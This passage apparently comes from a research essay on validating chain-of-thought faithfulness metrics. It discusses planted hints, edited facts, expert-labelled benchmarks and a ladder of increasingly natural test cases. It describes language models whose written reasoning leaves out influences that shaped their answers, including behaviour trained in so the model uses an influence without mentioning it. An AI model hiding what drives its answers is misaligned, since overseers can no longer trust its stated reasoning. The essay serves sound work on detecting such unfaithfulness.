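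The best explanation is that the model usually reads the written number but shifts its attention elsewhere when it detects an error. We still don't know how often the model truly relies on that number, because forcing the attention pattern also prevents the model from responding normally. Kang and colleagues tested only simple addition, where the model could probably find the answer without its trace.

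This is another way for a metric to fail on a planted case and succeed on a natural one. If the model stops using a step because somebody has altered it, a metric that relies on alterations will give the step a low score, but one computed from an unaltered run could still score it correctly.

Adding a hint can also change how a model reasons. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. A consequential step appeared in 58% of the model's responses without a hint, but in only 15% with a hint about the answer. The model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, so its answer was often nearly certain before it began to write, and no step could then make that answer much more likely.

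In Macar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the hinted answer became more likely as the trace went on. The two results are compatible because Macar and colleagues removed the hint from the prompt, while Du and colleagues left it in. But when faults are made with strong hints, most of the answers may be fixed before the reasoning starts. A metric that does well on those faults could do worse when an influence acts through the written reasoning.

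### Expert labels as a second yardstick

Researchers can avoid altering anything by asking experts to label ordinary traces. Shen and colleagues did this for FaithCoT-Bench, a set of over 1,000 traces from four language models on logic, factual questions, algebra and biology. Two experts labelled each trace independently, discussed their doubts and disagreements, and then checked each other's labels. For unfaithful traces, they also recorded the reason and the steps responsible.

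The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. But the researchers measured agreement after discussion and discarded cases that remained unresolved, so experts working independently would probably agree less.

The more serious limitation is that the experts saw only the text. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe the model's internal reasoning, so they use visible signs of unfaithfulness as a substitute. Skipped steps were the most common sign, at 24%, followed by selective explanations, at 20%, but a trace can omit a step without being false.

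Experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that a reader can miss many consequential steps, especially when the final answer is right. Du and colleagues trained language models to predict from the text alone which steps were consequential. Of the 0.5% of steps the models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 62% when the answer was wrong and 72% when it was right.

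The judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer, which made it easier to spot. Larger judges did better before this extra training, so stronger models might extract more from the text. Human experts may also notice things that these models missed. But the results give little reason to assume that a reader can identify the important steps in a correct solution.

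Expert labels are more convincing when they mark a trace as unfaithful than when they mark it as faithful. An expert can see an unexplained jump from 12 to 15, but has no reason to reject a sound derivation that the model wrote after recalling the answer.

Shen and colleagues' experts also labelled traces unfaithful more often when the answer was wrong (52%, 204 of 393) than when it was right (23%, 185 of 790). Models may be less faithful when they are wrong, or mistakes may make unfaithfulness easier to see.

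Language-model judges agreed best with the experts among the benchmark's eleven detection methods. One of the two judges had the highest F1 score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that judges are better at detecting unfaithfulness. But the judges and the experts looked for similar signs in the same text, so they could agree and both be wrong about the computation.

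Tests that altered the trace did better on some algebra problems than on factual questions. Shen and colleagues explain that a change is informative only if it affects a step that the answer depends on, and that this happens more often in algebra. Their explanation fits the evidence that few steps in a long trace affect the answer.

Expert labels are still useful alongside planted faults because they cover natural traces. A researcher could check whether the metric flags traces that experts rejected for a clear contradiction. Counting every flag on an expert-approved trace as a false alarm would be less useful, because the metric may have detected something that the text does not reveal.

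### A ladder from arithmetic to natural cases

No single test is both realistic and certain, so a researcher can run the same metric on a series of cases that become gradually more natural:

| Rung | What the researcher knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The answer that stepwise and skip-step reasoning would each give | Small models and very short traces |
| Edited facts | The fact that should support the answer, if the edit worked | A metric may only detect disagreement with the edit |
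| Behaviour trained in early | The influence that the model learned to use without mentioning | The researcher still chose the influence and the data |
| Natural cases | How often an influence changed the answers in a group | No certain label for a single trace |

At each of the first three rungs, the researcher should measure sensitivity and specificity, using controls from the same model on equally difficult questions. It also helps to decide in advance how large a drop between rungs would count as disagreement.

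If the results on arithmetic and edited facts agree, the metric's success probably does not depend on tiny models or formal notation. The researcher could then reasonably use it on other edited facts in similar language models. The agreement would not justify using the metric on a trace that is consistent with everything the model has learned.

If the results on edited facts also agree with those on behaviour trained in early, the metric is probably not just detecting a contradiction with the prompt. Researchers could then use it to look for similar influences that a model learned during training. They should use several methods to train in the planted behaviour, since Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between methods. Distilling students from DPO-trained teachers would add difficult cases using relatively few resources.

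The last step is harder because natural traces have no certain labels, but a researcher can still check whether the metric flags enough of them. For example, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview a job candidate, changing only the name on the résumé. Models almost never mention the effect of a name in such decisions. Suppose the model answers yes 50% of the time with one name and 30% with another. Then the name influenced at least 40% of the yes answers for the first name, by the calculation Bürger and colleagues used.

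Suppose also that the metric had a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.85 on the trained models. If those rates carry over and none of the traces mentions the name, it should flag at least

0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.39

of the yes answers in the first group. If it flags only 20%, its error rates have not carried over. A rate of 45% would be consistent with them, but extra false alarms could produce the same figure. The researcher should therefore also check how often the metric flags decisions that the name does not affect.

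Agreement at this last step would justify using the metric to estimate how often a similar influence affects similar decisions. It would give weaker support for judging any single trace.

Small differences between neighbouring rungs can also add up. If the researcher accepts a drop of 0.1 in Youden's J at each step between the first three rungs, a metric that starts at 0.6 on arithmetic could fall to 0.4 on trained behaviour and still pass both comparisons. The researcher should therefore also compare arithmetic directly with trained behaviour.
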